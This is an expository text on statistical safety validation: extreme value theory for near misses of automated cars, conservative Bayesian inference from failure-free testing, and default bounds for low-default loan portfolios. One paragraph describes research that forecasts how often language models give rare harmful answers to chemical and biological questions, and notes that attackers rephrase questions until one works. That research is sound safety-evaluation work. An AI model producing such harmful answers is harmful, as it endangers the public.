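The most common measure for vehicles is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or course. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. Researchers record the smallest value in each encounter. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) calculates time to collision from the sensor data of Waymo cars, again assuming that neither vehicle takes evasive action. Where paths cross, researchers often instead use post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other entering it.

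The brake threat number measures how hard a car would have to brake. It is the deceleration needed to avoid the collision, divided by the strongest deceleration the car can achieve. If the vehicle ahead holds a steady speed, the deceleration needed is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap. Once the brake threat number exceeds 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash. The table compares three encounters for a car that can brake at 8 m/s².

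| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Deceleration needed | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4 m | 2 s | 0.5 m/s² | 0.06 |
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | 0.31 |
| 30 m/s | 60 m | 2 s | 7.5 m/s² | 0.94 |

All three have the same time to collision, but the first is an ordinary moment in a car park and the third is almost a crash. Splitting, the simulation method that approaches a failure in stages, only needs a measure that ranks runs in the right order. Extreme value theory also depends on how far apart the values are, so two measures that rank every encounter identically can still give different estimates of the crash rate.

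### Two ways to fit the tail

The older method, block maxima, divides the record into equal blocks, such as days, and keeps the highest value from each. (For time to collision, where lower values are more dangerous, researchers first reverse the sign.) If the blocks are long enough, the maxima approximately follow the generalized extreme value distribution:

$$P(\text{maximum} \le z) = \exp\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right]$$

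The location $\mu$ sets where the distribution lies, the scale $\sigma$ sets how spread out it is, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially. A positive $\xi$ makes the tail heavier, and a negative $\xi$ gives the distribution an upper limit.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem justifies this under fairly general conditions. The highest value in a year is also the highest of the 12 monthly maxima. So if the maxima of long blocks settle into one distribution, the highest of several draws from it must follow the same distribution, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only the generalized extreme value family has this property.

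Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* applied block maxima to the brake threat number to compare collision risk with and without ACC, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The method wastes data when several close calls fall in the same block, because it keeps only one. The blocks also need similar conditions, so an hour of night driving shouldn't be treated as equivalent to an hour of rush-hour driving.

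The second method keeps every value above a threshold $u$. A companion theorem shows that, for a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. If a share $\zeta$ of all events exceeds the threshold, the probability that an event exceeds it by more than $y$ is

$$P(X > u+y) = \zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

When the shape is zero, this becomes $\zeta e^{-y/\sigma}$. Setting $y$ to the distance between the threshold and a failure gives the failure probability per event.

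The engineer first chooses the threshold. A threshold that is too low includes ordinary driving that doesn't follow the formula, and one that is too high leaves too few events. Where the formula holds, raising the threshold doesn't change the shape, and the average excess rises or falls in a straight line. So she plots both against the threshold and picks the lowest value above which the shape is steady and the line is straight. She then finds the shape and scale that make the observed excesses most probable, compares the fitted curve with the data, and extends it to the failure point. Åsljung warns that choosing a threshold often relies on experience, though the three automatic methods he tested all picked plausible ones.

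### How much the shape matters

The table shows the estimated failure probability for five shapes, assuming that 1% of events exceed the threshold, the scale is 1, and a failure lies 10 units beyond the threshold.

| Shape | Failure probability per event | Events per failure |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | No failures possible |
| −0.05 | 1 in 100 million | 105 million |
| 0 | 4.5 in 10 million | 2.2 million |
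| 0.10 | 1 in 100,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.20 | 4 in 100,000 | 24,300 |

The estimate changes by a factor of about 4,300 as the shape parameter goes from −0.05 to 0.20. At −0.10, the upper limit of the distribution falls exactly on the failure point, so the formula gives a failure probability of zero.

The engineer can't distinguish these shapes with a modest data set. The standard error of the estimated shape is roughly $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of events above the threshold. If she records 10,000 events, about 100 exceed the threshold. With a best estimate of 0, her 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.2, which includes every row of the table. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 1,500 events above the threshold, or 150,000 in total, and the interval would still include both 0 and −0.05.

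Even so, the extrapolation can improve on a count of failures. By the rule of three, 10,000 events without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. The failure rate in the most pessimistic row of the table is about seven times lower. This improvement assumes that the tail keeps the same form up to the point of failure. With a shape of 0, the highest of 100 excesses typically lies about 5 units above the threshold, so the engineer has no data for the second half of the distance to failure.

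### Predicted and recorded crashes

Researchers can test the method by comparing its predictions with crash records. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes an early application by Songchitruksa and Tarko, who in 2006 estimated the frequency of right-angle crashes at urban intersections from post-encroachment times. Their method needed no crash records and, unlike older methods, did not rely on a fixed number of near misses per crash.

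Work at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden showed that extrapolations from near misses depend heavily on how closeness to a collision is measured. In 2016, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared a measure tied to the collision itself with one tied to the moment when a collision becomes inevitable, and found the second more robust. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, confirmed with a larger field test that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions. Their aim was to validate autonomous vehicles, but people drove all the cars in the test.

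The table of encounters suggests why time to collision performs worse. At a closing speed of 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can't stop in time once the time to collision drops below 1.9 seconds. At 2 m/s, it can still stop with 0.13 seconds left. A time to collision of 1.5 seconds is therefore harmless at 2 m/s, but at 30 m/s it almost certainly leads to a crash unless the driver steers away. Extrapolation requires the frequencies to change smoothly as encounters get closer to a crash, which is more plausible for a measure that reaches its limit when the crash becomes unavoidable.

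The same group then checked the better measure against crash statistics. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, by Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, used 250,000 km of driving and found the estimates "reasonable" for rear-end collisions. The US has about two police-reported rear-end crashes per 3 million miles, so a driver has only a 10% chance of one over that distance. Driving 250,000 km without a collision would bound the rate at one per 83,000 km, nearly 30 times the US rate, so getting a plausible estimate from so little driving is an achievement.

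The test is lenient, though, and two thresholds gave different answers. With the curve fitted to only the few most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their being trained test drivers. That may be right, but a poor fit could produce the same result, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is correct.

The most detailed recent comparison covers five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, England. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated an hour of traffic at each intersection five times, using an existing model of driver behaviour trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the times to collision and compared the predictions with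 police-reported crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023. The table shows four of the intersections.

| Intersection | Recorded crashes per year | 95% interval | Prediction from five fits, averaged | Prediction from one pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.08–2.41 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| d | 2.67 | 1.15–5.25 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| e | 0.33 | 0.01–1.86 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

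Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results put all five predictions within the intervals. Pooling the hours and fitting one curve put three within them. The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the intervals come from only 17 crashes. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection, without any simulation, would also have scored 100%.

The two columns of predictions come from the same simulated traffic, yet at intersection b they differ by a factor of about 180. At intersection c, the pooled fit has a shape parameter of −0.33, so the fitted distribution ends at a time to collision of about 0.2 seconds. A crash means a time to collision of zero, so the fit implies that crashes there are impossible, but police recorded two in three years. The study also simulated weekday rush-hour traffic and scaled the result up to every hour of the year, including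 nights, which should make the predictions too high.

A traditional model, in which simulated drivers follow fixed rules, did worse. With its default settings, it either predicted zero or produced fits with a shape parameter below −1, where the standard fitting method is unreliable. Earlier studies got useful predictions from the same model after adjusting it to traffic recorded at the intersections. The new model needed no such adjustment, so planners could use it for an intersection that hasn't been built.

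Carmakers are also applying the method to their own field data. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) uses brake threat numbers from Volvo Cars vehicles to estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals. Those intervals reflect uncertainty in the fitted curve, but only a comparison with real crashes can show whether the curve applies to crashes.

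*On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Åsljung, 2022) proposes also using extrapolation as an alarm for cars already on the road. A monitor extrapolates from the fleet's near misses and stops the system if the estimated crash rate is too high. In a simulated field test, this monitor stopped unsafe versions much sooner than one that counted crashes. The extrapolation doesn't need to be as reliable for this use, because engineers can keep counting crashes at the same time.

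### Crashes that don't start as near misses

The method assumes that a crash is the most extreme kind of near miss. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes this assumption explicitly, placing ordinary interactions, conflicts and collisions on one spectrum. The assumption is plausible for a driver who follows too closely, since following a little more closely or reacting a little later turns a near miss into a crash. But it is much less plausible when a car fails to detect a pedestrian, because how well the car brakes for pedestrians it has detected then makes no difference.

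Suppose a car's close calls with pedestrians it detects extrapolate to one collision per 100 million miles. Once in 2 million miles, the car fails to detect a pedestrian who is about to cross its path. In four out of five of these cases the pedestrian jumps back or the car happens to pass clear, and in the fifth the car hits them. Undetected pedestrians then account for ten collisions per 100 million miles, and the true rate is 11 times the estimate. (These numbers are invented.)

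In this example, near misses of the second kind are only four times as common as the collisions. A test of 1 million miles has a 61% chance of containing no undetected pedestrian. In that case, the engineer would fit her curve entirely to near misses of the first kind, and her confidence interval would reflect only how much those vary.

Even if the car passes an undetected pedestrian at arm's length, its records may not show it, because its software calculates closeness only for objects it has detected. Åsljung notes that checking for missed objects would require a dependable reference sensor or something similar. In his earlier thesis, he also listed as open questions how ordinary sensor errors affect the estimates and whether the method works for automated vehicles as it does for human drivers.

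With a reference sensor, the engineer can treat the two kinds of failure separately. If the sensor confirms that the car missed no pedestrian in 1 million miles, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 misses per million miles. If one miss in five ends in a collision, the bound is 60 collisions per 100 million miles, compared with the one collision she extrapolated from near misses. She can still use the extrapolation to judge how well the car brakes, but the evidence about detection now determines the bound. For causes that nobody has thought of, she needs the methods for unseen kinds of failure described earlier.

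The Leeds study offers some evidence that near misses and crashes arise differently. Its simulated near misses were realistic enough to give usable predictions, but its simulated crashes were useless for this purpose. In five simulated hours, one intersection had one crash and another had 27, which scale up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year. Liu, Prato and Markkula think the training data contained too few crashes for the model to learn how people cause them. A model can therefore reproduce near misses well without reproducing what turns them into crashes.

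Extrapolating from near misses is safer for some false activations. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) applies extreme value estimation to emergency intervention systems. If such a system brakes whenever a danger score crosses a threshold, a near miss is a harmless situation in which the score almost reached the threshold. The same score triggers false activations, so they differ from near misses only in degree. A sudden sensor fault that sends the score from zero to its maximum would still give no warning.

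### Rare answers from language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used the same theory to predict how often models made by Anthropic would give harmful answers. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refused in a test may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer. The researchers calculated this probability, $p$, for each question and used it as the closeness measure. They converted it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one was, and extended the line to predict the score of the worst question in a much larger set. In their main tests, another model wrote 100,000 questions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of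 the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the tests of this kind, including those with smaller samples, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

This closeness measure has an advantage over a car's time to collision because it is the failure probability itself. However, fitting a straight line assumes that the shape parameter is zero, which leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Jones and colleagues propose testing other shapes and adding uncertainty estimates in later work. The fit uses only ten points, so the forecasts also depend on which questions happen to be in the sample. The forecasts were tested on at most about 1,000 times as many questions as the sample contained, but widely used models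 answer billions a day. The method also requires the test questions to come from the same distribution as the real ones. Someone trying to extract dangerous information will change their questions until one works, and the worst of those may be unlike anything in the sample.

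## Combining prior evidence with test results

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what engineers already know about a car, which can shorten a failure-free test by three quarters. But after a test without failures, the result depends heavily on how the engineers turn their knowledge into numbers. With conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only a few numbers and assume the worst about everything else.

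### Updating a failure rate

Suppose half of a factory's braking systems each fail in 1% of trials and the other half each fail in 4%. A randomly chosen system passes all 100 of its trials. The chance of this result is 36.6% for a system with the 1% failure rate and 1.7% for one with the 4% rate. The probability that the chosen system has the 1% failure rate is therefore 36.6/(36.6 + 1.7), or 96%.

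The general rule has the same form. For each possible failure rate $x$, multiply its prior probability by the chance that a system with that rate would pass, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

$$P(x \mid n \text{ clean miles}) = \frac{P(x)\,(1-x)^n}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,(1-x')^n}$$

Usually nobody knows the prior distribution of failure rates, so statisticians have proposed priors meant to express ignorance. The table shows three of them applied to a self-driving car, using the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark.

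| Prior for the death rate per mile | Probability of beating the benchmark after 10 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely | 10% | 275 million |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0 and 1 | 36% | 176 million |
| Each power of ten equally likely, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion | 72% | 96 million |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* points out that the uniform prior reproduces RAND's classical figure to within one mile. This prior amounts to 99% confidence, before any testing, that the car kills someone at least once every 100 miles, even though it looks neutral. The other two priors are no easier to justify in detail. Data with no failures can do little to correct a bad prior, whereas with many failures the choice of prior would hardly matter. If 43 people died, for example, supporting the same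 claim would require 6.40 billion miles under the uniform prior and 6.33 billion under the Jeffreys prior.

### The least favourable prior

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied conservative Bayesian inference, already used in fields such as nuclear safety, to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example that she is 90% confident the car meets its engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence after the test.

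Let $\varepsilon$ be the target failure rate, $t$ the prior confidence that the true rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and $p$ the higher rate to rule out. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below $p$ is $A/(A+B)$, where $A$ is the total weight of all rates below $p$ and $B$ is the total weight of the rest. The weight of each rate is its prior probability times the chance of $n$ failure-free miles at that rate. The least favourable prior makes $A$ as small and $B$ as large as possible.

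- Cars that meet the goal have total prior probability $t$. Their chance of a clean record is smallest if they only just meet it, so $A$ is at least $t(1-\varepsilon)^n$.
- The remaining probability, $1-t$, does the most damage if it all belongs to unsafe cars with the best chance of passing. Those have a rate of $p$, so $B$ is at most $(1-t)(1-p)^n$.

Her confidence is therefore at least

$$C = \frac{t(1-\varepsilon)^n}{t(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-t)(1-p)^n}$$

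Setting $C$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives, for small rates,

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\left[19(1-t)/t\right]}{p-\varepsilon}$$

The table uses the human benchmark for $p$ and two possible goals. The stricter goal, a hundredth of the human rate, is the one used in the published studies.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean miles, goal of 0.1 deaths per 100 million | Clean miles, goal of 0.0109 |
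|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million | 476 million |
| 50% | 297 million | 273 million |
| 80% | 157 million | 144 million |
| 90% | 75 million | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The derivation agrees with the theorem in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, which reports the same distances of 69 and 476 million miles. The prior confidence has a much larger effect on the required distance than the goal does, since making the goal nine times stricter changes the distance by less than a tenth. With the looser goal, the method needs fewer miles than the classical 275 million only if the prior confidence is above about 56%.

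An assessor who is already 95% confident that a car is safe enough doesn't need to test it. If the assessor starts at 90%, the test adds little evidence, because a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 44% chance of driving 75 million miles without a death, compared with a 5% chance of passing the classical test. Passing the 75-million-mile test only raises the odds that the car is safe enough from 9:1 to 19:1.

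No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not stated any beliefs about rates below it. Claims just above the goal require a lot of testing. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of 0.1, showing a rate below 0.12 takes 3.7 billion miles, compared with 2.5 billion in the classical calculation.

A lender can use the same formula. Bounding the rate of wrong-file refusals at 1% took 299 re-examined cases without such an error. If audits of the same software have already made the lender 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%, it needs only 83 error-free cases for the same 1% bound.

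Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a complete prior can add to what the assessor believes. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate. The least favourable prior with those three probabilities requires 39,000 to 47,000 failure-free demands for the same confidence, depending on the boundaries between the ranges. The uniform prior's smooth shape, for which there was no evidence, reduced the required testing by a factor of eight to ten.

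### After one death

A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed to show that a car is safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the stricter goal, the published formula gives a total of about 1.6 billion miles with one death, compared with 69 million with none. With a uniform prior, one death raises the total only from 275 million to 435 million.

This happens because the least favourable prior changes with the data. Under the new prior, a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, so a death is close to proof that this car doesn't meet it. To keep the answer finite, the assessor must set a lowest possible death rate. The study sets it at one death per million billion miles, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. Raising this minimum a hundredfold would cut the 1.6 billion miles to 1.1 billion, although nobody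 could tell the two minimums apart by testing.

### Correlated tests

The formula assumes independent trials, and even slight doubt about this can greatly weaken the bound. In one example from Salako and Zhao, a system passes 100,000 tests. The 99% bound on its failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but one in ten if she assigns a 0.35% probability to failures clustering.

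A long clean record can be evidence that the tests are correlated rather than that the system is reliable. If every test repeats the first result, a system that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 tests. If the tests were independent, it would almost certainly fail at least one, so an assessor's small initial doubt about independence grows as the clean record lengthens.

The doubt stops growing if the system might have no faults, since a perfect system also passes every test. Salako and Zhao think a simple nuclear protection system could plausibly be free of faults, but not a car that relies on machine learning. For the car, the assessor needs separate evidence about the tests, such as proof that they cover different situations.

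### Failures missing from the log

A log may also show no failures because it is incomplete. If it captures only half of all failures, 100 million miles with an empty log provide about as much evidence as 50 million miles with complete logging, and the worked example requires 151 million miles instead of 75 million. Companies rarely miss a death, but they can easily miss false activations.

The assessor may also doubt that the log works. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it records nothing, whether or not the car is safe. At first, miles with no recorded deaths still raise her confidence in the car. But after 10 billion miles, a car that just meets the goal of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles should have caused about ten deaths. An empty log would then almost certainly mean that the log wasn't working, and her confidence would fall back to the 90% she started with.

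Engineers can check a log against other records. In a US field trial of cars that exchange warning signals, analysts used synchronised video to classify alerts as valid, false or missed. Identifying a false activation of the brakes is harder, because braking changes what happens next. If a car brakes and there is no collision, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

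*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) leaves such errors out of its model and studies a log that records each failure but not its type. In its example, a monitor decides whether a car must intervene, so it can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a needed intervention. After 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who knows the failure's type needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who counts the failure without knowing its type needs about a thousand times fewer.

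A tester who has less information should not be able to justify a shorter test. The shortcut ignores the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes the kind of error that occurred, which would make the failure much stronger evidence against the monitor being tested. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of types that the log allows and using the lowest confidence. Their example sets targets far stricter than any real test could reach, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size.

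### Systems that change after testing

Developers want the miles driven by an old version to count for the new one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats an update like a move to a new city, using the assessor's confidence $\varphi$ that the new version is no worse than the old. If the old version drove $n_A$ clean miles and the new one $n_B$, the least favourable prior gives a confidence in the new version of about

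$$C = \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{a(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-t)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B} + (1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

where $a = t+\varphi-1$. The numerator represents the case where both versions meet the goal. In the denominator, the term with $1-t$ represents two unsafe versions, and clean miles by either make it smaller. The term with $1-\varphi$ represents an almost perfect old version that the update made unsafe. The old miles can't reduce it, because an almost perfect car would have driven them without a death anyway.

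The table shows how far the new version must drive if the old version has already driven the 69 million miles it needed for 95% confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Testing the new version from scratch would take 69 million miles if the assessor were 90% confident that it meets the goal. The old record therefore saves miles only if she is more than about 95% sure that the update did no harm. This comparison slightly understates the old record's value, because the formula includes her confidence that the old version meets its goal but no such confidence about the new one.

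*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies evidence from winter driving to the same car in summer, using an assessor's confidence that summer is no worse. In its example, she is 80% confident for each season that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse. The paper reports that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the winter scenarios raise her confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%.

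These percentages seem too high for a worst case, and the paper omits the proof. The following prior meets all its stated conditions:

| Probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | almost 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |

With 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, it gives a confidence of 84.7%, not 89.9%. The 90% is also a judgement. The example supports it by noting that the share of dangerous situations fell from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but does not calculate the 90% from those shares.

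### Releasing a fleet in stages

A company can also use early safe driving to justify the next, larger stage of a release. Salako and Muhammad describe work from 2022 by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that formalises this as "confidence bootstrapping". At each stage, the company calculates a conservative probability of operating without a failure for a limited period ahead.

Because the claim is now about future driving, the least favourable prior now assumes that the unsafe cars are good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to cause a death soon. Using the earlier prior here would make the result too optimistic, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* illustrates. The next table applies the formula from Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper to a fleet with 90% prior confidence in a death rate of at most 0.1 per 100 million miles.

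| Clean miles so far | Highest chance of a death in the next million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 million | 2.7% |
| 10 million | 0.47% |
| 100 million | 0.14% |

Human drivers have a 1.1% chance of causing a death over a million miles, and after 10 million clean miles even the worst-case risk is lower than that. The calculation can't justify the first million miles, so the company has to limit the danger in another way, for instance with safety drivers. The company also can't enlarge the fleet too quickly, because a stage as long as all previous driving combined carries a worst-case risk of at least 2.6%, however many clean miles came before.

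*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a similar approach without this formula. It would let a company release a car whose expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. Frequent software updates make this difficult, because each one weakens the evidence from earlier stages.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

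The assessor could base her prior confidence on a track record, meaning the share of similar systems, developed and verified in the same way, that met the same goal. By the zero-failure formula, supporting a prior confidence of 90% this way takes 29 earlier systems that all met the goal. Demonstrating that a single car meets a goal of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3 billion miles without a death. No carmaker has a record of 29 such systems, so for cars the assessor needs another basis for the 90%.

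Verification is more promising for simple parts. A backup system that only brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, and engineers can verify it with established methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* relies mainly on such systems to justify strong prior confidence. But a backup, like remote assistance, can't help when the car hasn't detected a pedestrian.

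Simulation can also raise the assessor's confidence, to the extent that she trusts the simulator. Records of earlier versions are harder to use. In a 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues fitted trends to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, when a human driver took over from the software. The fitted models help in planning tests, but the researchers advise against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or overlook a danger, and they may become less watchful as the software improves. A falling trend also doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement.

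The remaining source of prior evidence is expert judgement. In formal elicitation, an interviewer describes possible test outcomes and asks experts how surprised they would be by each. NUREG-1150, a well-known study of US nuclear power risks, obtained some of its probabilities through formal elicitation. The procedure makes experts' opinions easier to compare and check, though they may still be wrong.

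For road deaths, combining a prior with test results largely just moves the unverifiable part of the safety case into the prior. The assessor replaces 200 million miles of driving with a 90% prior that no record supports, and a company that wants to launch its car has a strong incentive to find experts who will say 90%.

Conservative inference makes the 90% judgement explicit. A regulator can ask for the evidence behind it and recalculate with 50%, which raises the required distance back to 297 million miles. With a complete prior, the same judgement would be harder to see because it would be contained in the shape of a curve. This is a good reason to prefer conservative inference to other Bayesian methods, but it isn't evidence that the 90% is correct.

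The objection is weaker when the target is less extreme. Suppose a farm robot is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 miles, and its maker is 90% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000. With that prior confidence, the robot needs to drive 830 miles without a failure instead of 2,995. If the regulator doubts the maker's confidence, the maker can test the robot for the other 2,165 miles.

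## Loan records with few defaults

A lender can put an upper bound on the default probability of borrowers who have never defaulted, much as an engineer does for the failure probability of a braking system that has never failed. It can also use evidence from riskier borrowers to tighten the bound for its best ones. But borrowers tend to default together in recessions, so a year without defaults is much weaker evidence of low risk than it would be if the loans defaulted independently.

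### What a credit model predicts

Credit models usually predict whether a borrower will default within a year, using facts such as income and past repayments. Banks that use such models to calculate how much capital they need sort borrowers into grades and give each grade one default probability. The international rules for these models, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), use the common limit of 90 days overdue, but also count borrowers as in default earlier if the bank thinks they are unlikely to pay in full. National supervisors may extend this limit to as many as 180 days for consumer loans, so someone four months behind can be in default in one country and not in another.

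A model's ranking is good if the borrowers it scores as riskier default more often. Its calibration is good if its probabilities match actual default rates, so that, for example, about 2% of borrowers given a 2% probability of default do default. Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave the ranking unchanged but ruin the calibration. A lender that accepts the best 80% of applicants needs only the ranking, but one that sets interest rates or capital reserves needs the probabilities too.

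Banks check calibration by comparing each grade's default rate with its predicted probability, which the BIS rules require at least once a year. The check works well for risky grades. If a model predicts 5% for a grade of 1,000 borrowers and the true probability is 15%, the bank will see about 150 defaults instead of 50. If the model predicts 0.1% for a grade of the same size, the bank expects one default. Four or more would occur only 2% of the time if the prediction were correct, so the bank might investigate at four. But if the true probability is 0.3%, three times the prediction, there is still a 65% chance of three or fewer defaults, which would not trigger an investigation.

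Even very large records of good borrowers contain few defaults. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) reproduces figures from the rating agency Moody's for companies rated investment grade, its four best grades. From 1990 to 2010 there were 54 defaults in 53,630 company-years, or 0.10% a year. Eleven of the 21 years had none, while 2002, 2008 and 2009 together had 39.

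Other portfolios have few defaults because they are small or new. A bank that lends to 60 governments gains only 60 borrower-years of evidence a year, and a year without defaults puts an upper bound of about 5% on their default probability. A lender that launched a new type of loan six months ago has hardly any borrowers who could be 90 days late yet.

### Borrowing evidence from riskier grades

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a method that banks now use widely. Their example is a portfolio with 100 borrowers in grade A, the best, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C. Nobody defaulted in the past year. The method assumes that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so that

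$$p_A \le p_B \le p_C$$

where each $p$ is the default probability of a grade. It makes no assumption about how far apart the grades are.

If defaults are independent, the chance of a clean year is the product of the chances for the three grades. Since B and C are at least as risky as A, replacing their default probabilities with $p_A$ can only raise the result:

$$(1-p_A)^{100}(1-p_B)^{400}(1-p_C)^{300} \le (1-p_A)^{800}$$

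The bank can therefore treat all 800 borrowers as evidence about grade A. Setting the right-hand side to 10% gives a 90% upper bound for $p_A$ of $1-0.1^{1/800}$, or 0.29%. For grade B, the bank can pool only B and C, because A's borrowers may be safer, and for grade C it can use only C's borrowers.

| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers in the pool | 90% upper bound | Bound without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
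| A | 100 | 800 | 0.29% | 2.28% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.76% | 0.76% |

Without pooling, grade A, the best grade, would have the highest bound because it has the fewest borrowers. Pooling lowers its bound by a factor of eight and makes the bounds follow the order of the grades.

The smaller upper bound for grade A depends entirely on the ranking. Suppose the bank is wrong about the ranking, and customers in grade A have a 1% default probability while those in B and C almost never default. The whole portfolio would have a 37% chance of a year without defaults, and after such a year the method would put grade A's default probability below 0.29%. A portfolio with no defaults can't reveal this mistake, so the ranking needs support from other evidence, such as data on similar borrowers at other banks.

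Pluto and Tasche also work through a year with two defaults in grade B and one in grade C. The 90% bounds rise to 0.83%, 0.95% and 1.29% for grades A, B and C. Grade A's bound nearly triples although none of its borrowers defaulted, because its pool now contains three defaults. All three bounds are more than twice the portfolio's actual default rate of 0.375%, but the grades can't all be that much riskier than their average.

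To reduce this excess, Pluto and Tasche suggest multiplying the three bounds by a common factor, so that their average equals the upper bound for the whole portfolio. This gives 0.65%, 0.74% and 1.01%. Scaling them to the actual default rate instead would give 0.29%, 0.34% and 0.46%, but would leave no safety margin.

A few defaults in a safer grade can also push its bound above that of a riskier grade. If grade B has two defaults and the riskier grade C has none, the 75% bound is 0.56% for B and only 0.46% for C. Pluto and Tasche's cautious remedy is to add imaginary defaults to C until its bound is higher than B's. They leave open how many defaults in safer grades should persuade a bank that its ranking is wrong.

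### When borrowers default together

The calculation so far treats defaults as independent, but a recession hurts many borrowers at once. The usual way to represent this is the one-factor model, which also underlies the Basel capital rules for banks. Each borrower's fortune for the year is the sum of a common part $S$, which represents the economy, and an individual part $\xi_i$. Borrower $i$ defaults if

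$$\sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_i \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

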